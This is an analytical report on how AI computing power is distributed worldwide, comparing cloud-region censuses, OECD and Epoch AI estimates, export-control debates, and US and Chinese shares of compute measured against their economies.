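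The census counts regions rather than chips, so China ranks ahead of the United States, with 27 regions that have GPUs to 22, although most of the Chinese regions relied on the V100. Cloud companies keep the number of chips in each region highly confidential. The experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed generally thought that American regions had more chips of any given type, so a count of chips would probably show more concentration. The census also leaves out TPUs, companies' private clusters and government machines. It places Finland in the Desert even though the country hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 AMD GPUs.

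The interviews provide some evidence for the company view. One expert argued that few customers do groundbreaking AI development, so a cloud company does better to put its best chips in a few very large sites than to spread them everywhere. Those sites went to the United States because the first large group of developers was there. If so, the distribution of computing power reflects a few companies' decisions about where to put shared equipment. But another expert expected cloud companies to build sites in Europe for customers who needed to train large models on data that they could not take out of the region. National law can evidently create demand for local data centres.

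### The OECD's measurements

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted the approach and has since revised it. Its paper *The geography of AI compute* applies the original 2023 data to OECD members. Thirteen had cloud compute suitable for both training and running models, four had compute suitable only for running them, and the others had none. The revised method covers nine cloud companies that receive over 70% of the world's public cloud spending.

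For its online data, the OECD replaced the manual survey with automated queries to cloud companies' systems. The unit is now the availability zone, which is one or more data centres within a region. The OECD grades each zone by the best chip offered there. The top grade is for chips that can train models, the second is for chips that can adapt existing models to new tasks, and the third is for chips that can only run models. Unlike the Oxford census, these data include TPUs and Trainium.

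The OECD's top grade is fairly easy to reach, and a country can hold it with no prospect of hosting a frontier training run. A zone with a single type of A100 for rent gets the same grade as one with Nvidia's much newer B300, and the OECD cannot tell how many of either chip there are. The A100 is six years old, and developers usually stop training frontier models on a chip before it reaches that age.

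*AI Compute Sovereignty*, a follow-up by the Oxford researchers Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, shows modest change after adding three European cloud companies to the original six. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the study found AI chips in 132 of 225 regions, across 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training. The new total partly reflects the longer list of companies. Brazil was the only South American country left, whereas the first census had also found V100s in Argentina, Chile and Peru. This difference may be due as much to a change in which chips were counted as to any withdrawal.

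The United States had 26 of the 132 regions, or about 20%, but roughly 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022. Region counts show where a customer can rent at least some compute, and they badly understate how concentrated the chips are.

### Three layers of jurisdiction

All five leading hyperscalers are American, so the US government has legal authority over all of them. The company view would be a stronger alternative to national comparisons if the largest owners of compute came from many countries.

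Hawkins and colleagues divide national control over compute into three layers: how much compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. A country often has control at one layer but not another. They found that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had compute on their territory owned by a domestic cloud company. Counting smaller local providers outside the nine companies studied might add other countries.

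Amazon's cloud region in Frankfurt, an example from the analyst firm theCUBE Research, illustrates these layers. Suppose a German hospital group rents Nvidia chips there to train a model on patient records. Because the data centre is in Germany, the EU's data protection law applies. German authorities could also use their territorial power to require an audit before training starts, as Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest, and could enforce this at the data centre itself.

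Amazon is an American company. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American law enforcement can obtain a warrant for data that a US company holds, wherever the data centre is. The US government could therefore order Amazon to hand over records that German law protects. The chips come from Nvidia, also an American company, so US export rules apply to them before they reach Frankfurt.

These powers are not interchangeable. The American warrant gives Washington access to data but not control of the processors. Germany could shut the site down, but it could not make Nvidia supply the next generation of chips. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a legal claim to a data centre gives a government control only if it can enforce the claim, the company cooperates and international agreements allow it.

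Richardson and colleagues also tried to measure how common such cases are. They collected public reports on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, worth about $360 billion, and identified the operator where they could. American companies ran 18% of the projects but 48% by value, and 56% by value among projects described as serving AI. Confirmed domestic operators had 11% of the total value. The researchers then added an estimate from Synergy Research Group that 54% of the world's compute capacity is inside the United States:

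share within possible US legal reach = 54% + (46% × 48%) ≈ 76%

The result is very approximate. It uses the cost of a project as a stand-in for its computing power, and the 54% is not specific to AI chips. No operator could be identified for 36% of the value, which the formula in effect counts as not American-operated. Among projects with a known operator, American companies accounted for about 75% of the value, and applying that proportion to all foreign projects would raise the total to about 88%. The true figure could be lower because data on China are missing and Chinese data centres are less likely to have American operators.

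Customers seem to care about a cloud company's nationality. In a Gartner survey of 241 technology chiefs in Western Europe, cited by theCUBE Research, 61% said geopolitics would lead them to move towards local cloud providers. These are stated intentions, and moving is expensive. American companies have responded with "sovereign" services that promise more local control over data and operations. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these can increase domestic control over infrastructure and data. According to CIO Dive, the study also predicts that buyers will remain "structurally dependent" on the sellers for the long term.

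A country that switched to a local data centre operator would probably still use American-designed chips. In Richardson and colleagues' dataset, every AI project whose GPUs were recorded used American-designed ones, whoever ran the data centre.

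## The view that the frontier is divided: a lasting American lead, or two rival systems

American dominance in chip design lets the US government decide which countries may buy the most advanced AI chips, and since 2022 it has used that power mainly against China. Analysts who see this control as the most important fact about AI computing power agree that the frontier is divided. Some expect the United States to keep its lead for years, while others expect China to build a separate system out of its own chips, networks and software, and to narrow the gap.

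### The case for a lasting American lead

Lennart Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, put the case in a form that does not depend on American models being better. Writing in April 2025, when he led research on compute at the American research institute RAND, he expected Chinese developers to match the best American models within the year. He thought the lasting advantage lay in total compute, where he put the United States ahead by about ten to one. (Epoch AI's newer shares, 72% and 10%, give about seven to one.)

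Heim compares compute to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it cannot make many, try out variants or spread its fixed costs over many sales. A country with few chips can likewise train one competitive model, since even American companies use only a fraction of their compute for frontier training, but it has less left for experiments, serving users and supporting several rival developers.

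He also describes AI systems as virtual employees, whose number depends on compute:

AI workers = compute available ÷ compute each worker needs

Ten times the compute can run ten times as many AI workers, provided each worker needs the same amount in both countries. If Chinese developers needed only half as much for the same task, the American advantage would fall to five to one. Some American capacity also serves foreign customers, which further reduces the advantage at home. Worse software on Chinese chips would increase the American advantage.

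Chris McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, argues that the American lead will grow. He thinks China already equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, so the American advantage rests on chips alone. Using Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans, he calculated that the best American chip's lead over Huawei's best would grow from five times as powerful to seventeen times by late 2027, measured by total processing performance (TPP). Even on very generous assumptions about Huawei's output, he expected the total computing power of the chips it makes to fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027.

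Together these arguments describe a loop in which American cloud companies spend their large revenues on chips. Their orders pay for the next designs and fill TSMC's most advanced production lines. Better chips make each computation cheaper, so the cloud companies can serve more customers at home and abroad and use the revenue to buy more chips. A rival starting its own loop needs finished chips, high-bandwidth memory, a foundry or the machines to equip one, and the United States and its allies can withhold all of them. McGuire argues that Chinese cloud companies invest far less than American ones mainly because they cannot get enough chips to fill new data centres. If so, export controls reduce Chinese investment as well as Chinese imports.

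*Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, adds a political reason. It estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the advanced chips suitable for AI development, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and it expects these shares to stay about the same. It considers the existing controls weak, but expects the White House to be able to tighten them once it takes the possibility of an AI arms race more seriously, because TSMC depends on American and allied equipment. This forecast is more modest than McGuire's, since China can hold a constant share only if its compute grows as fast as the world's.

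### What its holders recommend

These estimates do not determine what a government should do. Heim wants officials to close gaps in the controls faster, but also to stop treating every good Chinese model as a policy failure and instead use the American surplus of compute to spread AI through the economy. McGuire wants to keep Nvidia's H200 out of China. He estimated that three million of them in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

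*Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, opposes selling China the B30A, a half-sized version of Nvidia's then flagship B300. It also recommends barring all exports to China of the immersion lithography machines that can make advanced AI chips, including those one generation behind EUV. It argues that banning the chips protects the American lead now and banning the machines protects it later.

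Someone could accept the estimates and reject the advice, since a large lead might equally be a reason to sell more chips. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, takes roughly this position in *'I take full responsibility'*, his prepared remarks to members of Congress in December 2026. He agrees that the United States should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country, but he also wants American companies to compete for other customers within limits set by national security.

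### What a lasting lead has to assume

IFP's scenarios show how much depends on enforcement. Counting compute in B300 equivalents, IFP expected American designers to supply 6.89 million in 2026 and Chinese designers 167,000. It assumed that American buyers get 75% of the American-designed chips that do not go to China. When supply is fixed, so that each chip smuggled to China is one fewer for everyone else, the arithmetic is:

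American lead = 0.75 × *U* × (1 − *s*) ÷ (*D* + *s* × *U*)

Here *U* is the American-designed supply, *D* is Chinese production and *s* is the share of American-designed chips smuggled to China. With no smuggling, the American lead is 31 to one. If 4% of the chips are smuggled, the lead falls to about 11 to one, because the smuggled chips, equivalent to 276,000 B300s, exceed China's entire expected production. Legal sales of the B30A would cut the lead to less than four to one. In IFP's most extreme scenario, where other American designers also sell comparable chips to China, China comes out slightly ahead. The United States would evidently keep a large lead despite a fair amount of smuggling, but a change in its export policy might end that lead.

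Both have happened to some extent. Heim reports that TSMC made about three million dies for Huawei through a Chinese front company, enough for the equivalent of about a million H100s. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, as in Colossus, that would be about another million. Much of their evidence is private, and the trade statistics they publish also include ordinary servers, so the figure is uncertain. President Trump declined to allow sales of the B30A to China but approved the H200 in December 2025. Eleven months later his administration restricted the computing power that data centres abroad can rent to Chinese companies.

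A lasting American lead also requires China to stay slow at making chips. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that the gap between the best Chinese and Western chips in 16-bit speed had shrunk from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold. McGuire forecasts a widening gap using a different measure, but the difference in period probably matters more. Many of the Ascend chips behind Huawei's progress contained dies made at TSMC, so the trend from those years is likely to overstate what Huawei can do with Chinese factories. The published plans also suggest slower progress. McGuire's forecast will still fail if Chinese factories learn to make denser chips in volume, even if no American chips reach China.

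### The case for a second system

Huawei's executives concede that their individual chips are weaker. According to *Huawei Executive*, the newsletter Geopolitechs' account of two speeches in August 2025, Zhang Ping'an, the head of Huawei Cloud, said the company trades space, bandwidth and energy for computing power. His colleague Tao Jingwen said Chinese hardware companies should already be able to overcome most of the bottleneck caused by American restrictions.

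In *Huawei's Interconnect Bet*, Leon Liao explains in four steps how this could work. He calls the result a second-best system, but one that China can obtain, deploy and keep improving.

Huawei combines weaker chips in larger clusters. Slow links leave many chips idle during training, so adding chips to an ordinary network gives diminishing returns. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses optical links to connect each of its 384 Ascend 910C chips to every other, so software can treat them more like one machine. The table compares the CloudMatrix with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, using the figures Liao cites.

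| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit speed (thousand trillion operations per second) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| High-bandwidth memory (terabytes) | 49.2 | 13.8 | 3.6 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 559 | 145 | 3.9 |

Huawei's system is faster as a whole, but it needs 3.2 times as many chips and 2.3 times as much electricity for the same computing speed. Huawei plans much larger versions, with 8,192 chips in the next one.

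Electricity is the second step. *The Weakest Link*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, puts China's total electricity consumption at around double that of the United States, which leaves more room to supply inefficient machines. CloudMatrix draws some 320 kilowatts more than an Nvidia system of equal speed, which would draw about 240. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running it all year would cost about $220,000 extra before cooling. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* (November 2026) quotes an analyst who puts the price of a CloudMatrix at $8 million, so the extra electricity would cost less than 3% of the purchase price each year. A country with spare generating capacity can easily bear that cost, and the high purchase price is a much bigger obstacle for small developers.

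Third, Huawei has customers with few alternatives. Companies that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips have to consider Ascend, and their orders help pay for new designs and factories. The Chinese government adds to this demand by urging companies to use domestic chips and, as The Straits Times reported, by withholding approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong.

The last step is software. Nvidia's CUDA, the programming tools that most AI developers rely on, had a twelve-year start on Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Huawei sends engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help move programs from CUDA to CANN. Liao expects each difficult case to produce improvements that make the next one easier, so that more customers lead to better software, which attracts more customers. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) reports that the Chinese government also funds two Chinese chip companies, Denglin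 and Moore Threads, to develop alternatives to CUDA.

The second system's prospects look better if its purpose is to run useful AI throughout the Chinese economy. Kyle Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. The American bank JPMorganChase describes China as betting on adoption, scale and the use of AI in physical systems. Heim, who expects a lasting American lead, also thinks large-scale deployment matters more than having the best model. He and Liao therefore largely agree on what to measure, and differ mainly over whether Huawei can supply enough chips for that deployment.

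### What a second system has to assume

Using more chips in place of better ones is expensive when many of the chips come out of the factory defective. The number of dies a factory must start depends on its yield, the proportion that work:

dies started = working dies needed ÷ yield

Blablová and Rahman cite yields below 50% for SMIC, China's leading foundry, and 90% for TSMC on the same generation of process. IFP cites 5–20% for Huawei's Ascend chips and uses 60% for Nvidia's. In the comparison above, it takes 3.2 Ascend chips to match one Nvidia chip. If both chips used the same number of dies, Huawei would have to start nearly 6 dies for every one of Nvidia's at yields of 50% and 90%. Using IFP's figures, with Huawei's yield at 12.5%, the middle of the range, it would need about 15. These are estimates from 2025, and yields normally improve with practice, but the argument for a second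 system depends on the assumption that they will.

Larger clusters also use more memory. For the same speed, CloudMatrix has more than twice as much high-bandwidth memory as Nvidia's system. The United States has restricted exports of that memory to China since December 2024, and IFP expected Chinese companies to make almost none of it in 2025. Huawei's approach makes up for slow processors by using more memory, which is also scarce, so China has to make both in volume.

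On software, Blablová and Rahman cite a test by the Chinese developer DeepSeek in which an Ascend 910C delivered about 60% of an H100's performance, compared with the 76% implied by its specifications. RAND counted fewer than ten models trained on Huawei hardware by mid-2025. Running finished models is easier, and Tencent and ByteDance planned to use Huawei chips for that and save their Nvidia chips for training. Liao acknowledges that Huawei's route is unproven in frontier training, where one unreliable component can hold up thousands of chips for weeks. The second system might therefore be able to serve users in China well before it can train the largest models. Blablová and Rahman expect the extra costs to leave China at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade, though not to prevent it from training frontier models.

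### Whether controls slow Chinese substitution or speed it up

Huang told Congress that restricting American suppliers can give companies such as Huawei "a protected home market", where they can build scale before competing abroad. He compared this to 5G telephone networks, where he thinks the United States ceded leadership to China. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, since Huang estimated in 2025 that the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion to it that year. But people with different interests make similar arguments. *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who say American pressure could speed up the shift to domestic chips. An unnamed scholar who advises the Chinese government told The Straits Times that the controls gave China "a window period to grow ourselves".

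IFP rejects the argument on two grounds. Chinese chipmakers already have more customers than they can supply, so a buyer that Nvidia loses just joins their queue. Beijing also reserves part of the market for Chinese companies whatever Washington does, so American sales would take little of that market from them.

Events since have mostly supported IFP on both points. An analyst at the bank Maybank told The Straits Times that SMIC was running at 98% of capacity and that buyers were waiting more than a year for the latest chips. Beijing's decision to hold back the H200s also shows that it will protect the market itself. But IFP thought Chinese restrictions on Nvidia's chips would probably be short-lived, and McGuire said they were almost certainly a negotiating tactic. A year later they look more like settled policy, so Huawei may get its protected market even if Washington relaxes the controls.

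Some of the disagreement comes from treating controls on finished chips and controls on chipmaking equipment as one policy, though they affect Huawei in opposite ways. Chip controls send customers to Huawei, and equipment controls limit how many of them it can supply. Huang is talking about chips, while IFP's answer depends on the equipment controls working. Even if they do work, unfilled orders give Huawei a reason to build factories, and the customers it does supply help improve its software. RAND finds evidence for both effects: controls have delayed Chinese mass production of AI chips by years, but have probably strengthened parts of the country's chip industry.

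Market shares are a poor way to judge which effect is larger. Blablová and Rahman put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at 90% before the controls, and an analyst quoted by The Straits Times put it at 55% in 2025. Chinese companies' share would have risen even if they had made no more chips, because Nvidia sold fewer. A better test is whether China ends up with more computing power than it would have had without controls. Suppose the controls cut the compute China adds each year to a quarter of what it would have added, and that without them its purchases would have grown 2.5-fold a year, like world sales. China's annual additions would then have to grow 3.3-fold a year for five years to catch up with the level expected without controls, and it would take longer still to make up the total lost in the meantime.

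Controls do seem to slow China down in the short run. After the United States restricted rentals from foreign data centres in November, Tencent said its next generation of models could take longer to develop, and Alibaba said it might scale back its long-term plans for data centres. Neither announcement is much evidence of how good Chinese chips will be in 2030. Nvidia has meanwhile moved closer to its critics' position. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that the company accepts limits on which chips go to countries of concern and how many, and is applying the new rental rules worldwide.

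### Five questions that decide between the views

The answers to the following questions depend on whether compute is seen as one frontier, a contest between companies, an American lead or two rival systems.

1. **Who has the chips?** If the large economies had compute roughly in proportion to their size, one worldwide frontier would be a fair approximation. A large American share is consistent with the company view as well as with both versions of a divided frontier, so this count cannot decide between those three.
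2. **Who can make them?** An American lead is more secure if only TSMC and its allied suppliers can produce advanced AI chips in quantity. A second system needs Chinese factories to produce both processors and memory.
3. **Do borders hold?** The company view requires customers to be able to rent the best chips from abroad. Smuggling and rentals weaken American control, but they also reduce the pressure on Chinese companies to switch to domestic chips.
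4. **Does the gap show in the models?** If developers with a tenth of the compute keep producing comparable models, forecasters lose little by assuming one frontier for what AI can do. Heim's argument would survive, because it concerns how much AI a country can run.
5. **Will the gap last?** A lead of ten to one closes in a little over three years if the follower's compute doubles each year relative to the leader's, and in more than twelve if it gains 20% a year.

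## How much AI computing power the United States and China have

Most estimates of the American share of the world's AI compute fall between 70% and 80%. Estimates of China's share range from 5% to 15%, and much of that variation comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

| Source | Period | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, customs records | 2022 to mid-2026 | New compute, by location | 72% | about 10% |
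| Pilz and colleagues | March 2025 | Known AI supercomputers, by location | 75% | 15% |
| Epoch AI, chip owners | End of 2025 | All compute sold so far, by owner | at least 71% | just over 5% |
| ChinaTalk | April 2026 | Compute that Chinese users own or rent | no estimate | about 14% |

The American figure for owners is the share of the five hyperscalers alone. Other American companies, such as xAI and CoreWeave, would raise it.

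### Following the chips through customs

Epoch AI's customs-based estimate of October 2026 has the widest coverage of the four. According to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), it uses customs data because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, whoever designed them, so chips for buyers elsewhere have to pass through customs at least once. Chinese-made chips don't have to, so Epoch AI adds an estimate of China's own production.

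Customs officers record goods by type and value, which makes it difficult to convert trade data into compute. US Federal Reserve staff (2026) found that US imports under the customs code for GPUs were far below what TSMC's production for Nvidia would suggest. One plausible reason is that many GPUs enter the country inside servers or graphics cards, which have their own codes. The broader code for integrated circuits mixes AI chips with many others, and two countries may classify the same product differently. Misjudging how much compute a million dollars of servers contains does not affect national shares if the error is the same for every country, but it distorts them if some countries import a larger proportion of ordinary servers under the same codes.

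According to Epoch AI figures reported by Banyan Hill, the United States received 60–63% of new compute in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. The average for the whole period, weighted by the compute delivered each year, is also about 72%.

Global sales give a rough check on that average. The world had about 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, about 8 million of these were sold in 2024 or earlier and 12 million in 2025, and suppliers added nearly 12 million more in the first half of 2026.

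| Period | New compute worldwide (H100e, approximate) | American share of new compute | American share of the total at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2024 | 8 million | 60–63% | 62% |
| 2025 | 12 million | 72% | 68% |
| First half of 2026 | 12 million | 78% | 72% |

The result is close to Epoch AI's overall figure, so the yearly series is at least consistent with the total. On these numbers, the American share of the stock rose by six percentage points in 2025 and by about four more in the next six months. The rest of the world, including China, received about 38% of new compute until 2024 but only 22% in early 2026.

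China's share depends on whether one counts chips or computing power. Banyan Hill reports that China received about 18% of the world's AI chips but less than 10% of the compute. If China had 18% of the chips and 10% of the compute, everyone else had 82% and 90%, and the average chip in China was about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere:

(10 ÷ 18) ÷ (90 ÷ 82) ≈ 0.5

### Counting known machines

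Pilz and colleagues counted supercomputers instead of shipments. Their shares, 75% for the United States and 15% for China, are now a year and a half old and depend on which systems left public evidence.

Chinese AI supercomputers are probably harder to find than American ones. Federal Reserve staff, who used similar data up to July 2025, included only verified Chinese systems and called the result a lower bound. They left China out of their chart of planned clusters because they had too little information. American plans are more widely reported, and Epoch AI's list of AI supercomputers includes a rumoured $200 billion Meta campus, which Epoch labels unlikely.

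Machines missing from the dataset should lower China's share, yet 15% is the highest of the estimates by location. The number format used to measure speed may well explain this. The United States' 75% share is five times China's 15%, which is close to the ratio of the two countries' totals in 16-bit speed (4.8 to one) and well below their ratio in H100e (7.7 to one). Dividing their combined 90% in the H100e ratio would give the United States about 80% and China about 10%. China's share would then match the customs-based estimate, though the dataset covers so few machines that the match could still be luck.

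A newer list, from Epoch AI, covers only very large AI data centres. By July 2026 it included more than 60 in operation or under construction, with a capacity of about 12 million H100e, or 27% of the world's compute (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Three of them were in China. The list is useful for working out who could host a frontier training run, but it is a poor guide to national totals because it leaves out nearly three quarters of the world's compute, and China may have much of its share in medium-sized sites that do not qualify.

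### Chips that Chinese companies bought

The lowest figure for China comes from Epoch AI's ownership data. Epoch AI says its Chinese category consists mainly of Huawei's Ascend chips and the Nvidia and AMD chips designed to comply with American export rules.

Chinese companies held about 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, up from 244,000 at the beginning of 2024, according to an Epoch AI estimate in a press report quoted by the newsletter Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. Their holdings therefore grew 2.2-fold a year, while Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The two rates are not fully comparable, because Epoch AI's data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, in 2023 for Google and in 2024 for the other designers, so part of the measured world growth may just reflect better coverage. But Epoch AI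 also reports that the Chinese share has fallen.

Epoch AI tracks five chip designers, and Huawei is the only Chinese one. Chips from smaller Chinese companies such as Moore Threads are missing, so the 5% is probably a little low even as a count of legal purchases.

### ChinaTalk's two totals

ChinaTalk published two estimates of China's AI computing power on consecutive days in April 2026. Aqib Zakaria added up every source of chips he could identify, and Nick Corvino worked out how many chips China's AI workloads would need. They did not compare results until both had finished, and both arrived at about 2.8 million H100e, though Corvino quotes Zakaria's figure as 2.7 million. Epoch AI estimates the world total at 20 million H100e, so China's share would be 14%, which ChinaTalk rounds to an eighth.

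Zakaria's total is the sum of chips that Chinese companies bought legally from abroad, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and chips rented in other countries. He is most confident about legal purchases, because the sellers are public companies that disclose a good deal about their Chinese sales in their accounts.

| Chips bought legally from abroad | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (until October 2022) | 198,000 | 62,000 |
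| Nvidia A800 (until October 2023) | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 (until October 2023) | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 (until April 2025) | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | 35,500 | 22,000 |
| Total | 1,966,000 | 463,000 |

Three quarters of these chips were H20s, but they supplied less than half of the compute. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with about 15% of the arithmetic speed of its H200. Purchases like these are a large part of the reason China has 18% of the world's chips but a much smaller share of its computing power.

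Zakaria estimates that China has 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e, and he is confident only that his total is right to within a factor of ten. His 90% range for legal purchases is narrow, from 395,000 to 570,000 H100e, but they make up only a sixth of the total. Smuggled chips add about 450,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025, which leaves about 1.9 million for Chinese-made and rented chips. Zakaria says he knows least about renting and smuggling. In November, ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* put rented foreign chips at two fifths of China's compute. If that fraction applies to Zakaria's April total, China rented about 1.1 million H100e and made about 0.8 million.

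Corvino had fewer hard figures for ChinaTalk's estimate from workloads. For business customers, his largest category of inference, he started from an OpenAI report that about 200 organisations each used more than a trillion tokens a year (tokens are the word fragments that a model processes) and about 9,000 each used more than 10 billion. Processing those minimum amounts would take about 41,000 H100s running all year. He added a rough allowance for other American suppliers and assumed that Chinese businesses use about 40% as much as American ones, which gave 50,000 H100e for China. This implies an American total of 125,000, two thirds of which has no disclosed figure behind it. He is even less sure of the 45,000 H100e he assigned to surveillance, military and industrial systems. He found that some 300 million casual chatbot users need only about 1,000 H100e between them.

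For training, he took the 2.8 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model and raised the figure by half because he thinks Chinese developers have reasons to understate their compute. He then scaled this up to cover five large companies, ten smaller ones and five state or military-related bodies, and added allowances for failed experiments and for video, image and driving models. The total is 298 million H100-equivalent hours a year, about 70 times the adjusted V3 figure.

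Inference and training together gave him a minimum installed base of 558,000 H100e. To get from there to all the chips China has, he assumed that only 20% of them are operating at any given moment:

total chips = 558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

His full range of 10–30% for this share gives a total of 1.9 to 5.6 million. Each percentage point changes the total by about 140,000 (the article gives 186,000, which does not follow from its own numbers).

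This last step looks wrong, or at least very generous. The 558,000 already includes idle time, since Corvino assumed that inference chips run 55% of the time and training clusters run four months a year. The compute running at an average moment is about 237,000 H100e for inference and 34,000 for training. Dividing their sum by 20% gives about 1.4 million, which is half his published figure and below the bottom of Zakaria's range. The larger number could be right if the 20% is the share of chips that companies have put into service, but then four fifths of China's AI chips would be in storage, in transit or waiting for installation. That is hard to believe, because China is smuggling in chips.

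The agreement between the two estimates is therefore much weaker evidence than it appears. Zakaria's count is better, but it puts China's share of the world's compute anywhere from 9% to 24%.

### From 5% to 15%

Most of the difference between the estimates for China disappears when smuggled and rented chips are added to Epoch AI's ownership estimate, which leaves them out. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, and the ChinaTalk figures imply about 1.1 million H100e of rented compute. The table divides each running total by 20 million.

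| Compute counted as Chinese | Added (H100e) | Running total (H100e) | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold openly to Chinese companies, including Huawei's | 1.16 million | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Smuggled chips | 0.66 million | 1.82 million | 9% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.1 million | 2.9 million | 15% |

The middle row is roughly the compute inside China, and it is close to the 10% in the customs records. The last row is compute in Chinese use. It is close to ChinaTalk's 14% but doesn't independently confirm it, because the rented amount is ChinaTalk's own estimate. The other two rows use none of ChinaTalk's data, and their total of 1.8 million is close to Zakaria's total of about 1.7 million for purchased, smuggled and Chinese-made chips.

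The 15% from Pilz and colleagues matches the last row only by coincidence. Their figure counts machines on Chinese territory and excludes rented ones, and its size apparently results from the 16-bit measure.

Epoch AI's ownership figure also differs from the computing power located in China because it includes any data centres that Chinese companies own abroad and omits foreign companies' chips inside China. Without knowing where those chips are, nobody can tell how far these two errors offset each other.

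Customs records probably capture some smuggled chips but not all. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. An estimate based on Malaysia's records would therefore place most of those servers in Malaysia. Using China's records would place them in China, but would still miss any that smugglers hid from both customs services.

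The estimates also end at different dates. The customs series includes the first half of 2026, when the American share of new compute was at its highest, while the ownership and smuggling figures stop at the end of 2025. If China's share of new compute fell in those six months, its share of the stock at the end of 2025 was somewhat more than 10%, slightly above the 9% in the table. Chips from Chinese designers that Epoch AI does not track could explain part of the gap.

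All of these shares are based on arithmetic speed, which undervalues some of China's chips. Zakaria notes that the H20 has unusually high memory bandwidth and is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models (inference). Counting each H20 as a full H100 would raise China's total from 2.8 million to 4.1 million H100e. That would overstate the gain in China's share, because many of the newest American chips also have more memory bandwidth than the H100 and would have to be counted higher too. Still, China's position is probably better in inference than in training, at least as far as the H20s are concerned.

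Electricity gives a much larger Chinese share than any count of chips. According to forecasts from the International Energy Agency that the Indian news outlet ABP Live reports, American data centres will use 240 terawatt-hours more in 2030 than in 2024, an increase of 130%, and Chinese ones 175 terawatt-hours more, an increase of 170%. The amounts for 2024 follow by division:

United States: 240 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 185 terawatt-hours, or 45% of the world's 415

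China: 175 ÷ 1.70 ≈ 103 terawatt-hours, or 25%

Most of the gap between China's 25% share of data-centre electricity and its 10% share of AI compute probably has little to do with AI. The electricity figures cover every data centre, including those that run websites, payments and company databases, and China has many of these. Less efficient chips account for some of the rest. Huawei's CloudMatrix uses 2.3 times as much electricity as Nvidia's system for the same speed. If all of China's AI chips were that inefficient, its 10% of the world's AI compute would need about 20% of the electricity that AI chips use. That is an upper limit, since many of the chips in China are Nvidia's.

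### Parity ratios for the two countries

The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* of October 2025 put 2025 output at about $30.6 trillion for the United States, $19.4 trillion for China and $117 trillion for the world. At market exchange rates, the United States therefore produced 26% of the world's output and China 17%. The table gives the resulting parity ratios.

| Estimate | American share | American ratio | Chinese share | Chinese ratio |
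|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customs records, 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% | 2.8 | 10% | 0.6 |
| Known supercomputers, March 2025 | 75% | 2.9 | 15% | 0.9 |
| Chip owners, end of 2025 | at least 71% | at least 2.7 | just over 5% | 0.3 |
| Compute in use, ChinaTalk | no estimate | | 14% (9–24%) | 0.8 (0.5–1.4) |

The American ratio varies much less than China's. It would be 2.3 at the 60% of new compute that the United States received in its weakest year, and it is 3.0 at the 78% of early 2026. China's ratio is three times as high on one estimate as on another, and at the top of ChinaTalk's range the country would have more compute than is proportionate to its economy. That would require Chinese companies to be using 4.8 million H100e, more than two and a half times what they have according to Epoch AI's estimates of ownership and smuggling.

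The choice of GDP figures matters less than the choice of compute figures. If newer data moved either country's share of world output by one percentage point, the American ratio would change by about 0.1 or China's by about 0.04. Adjusting for purchasing power has a larger effect, since it reduces the American share of world output to about 15% and raises China's to about 20%. The customs-based ratios would then be 4.8 for the United States and 0.5 for China.

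The two countries look much more alike when measured by 2024 data-centre electricity, with ratios of 1.7 for the United States and 1.5 for China. China evidently has plenty of data centres for an economy of its size but is short of AI chips.
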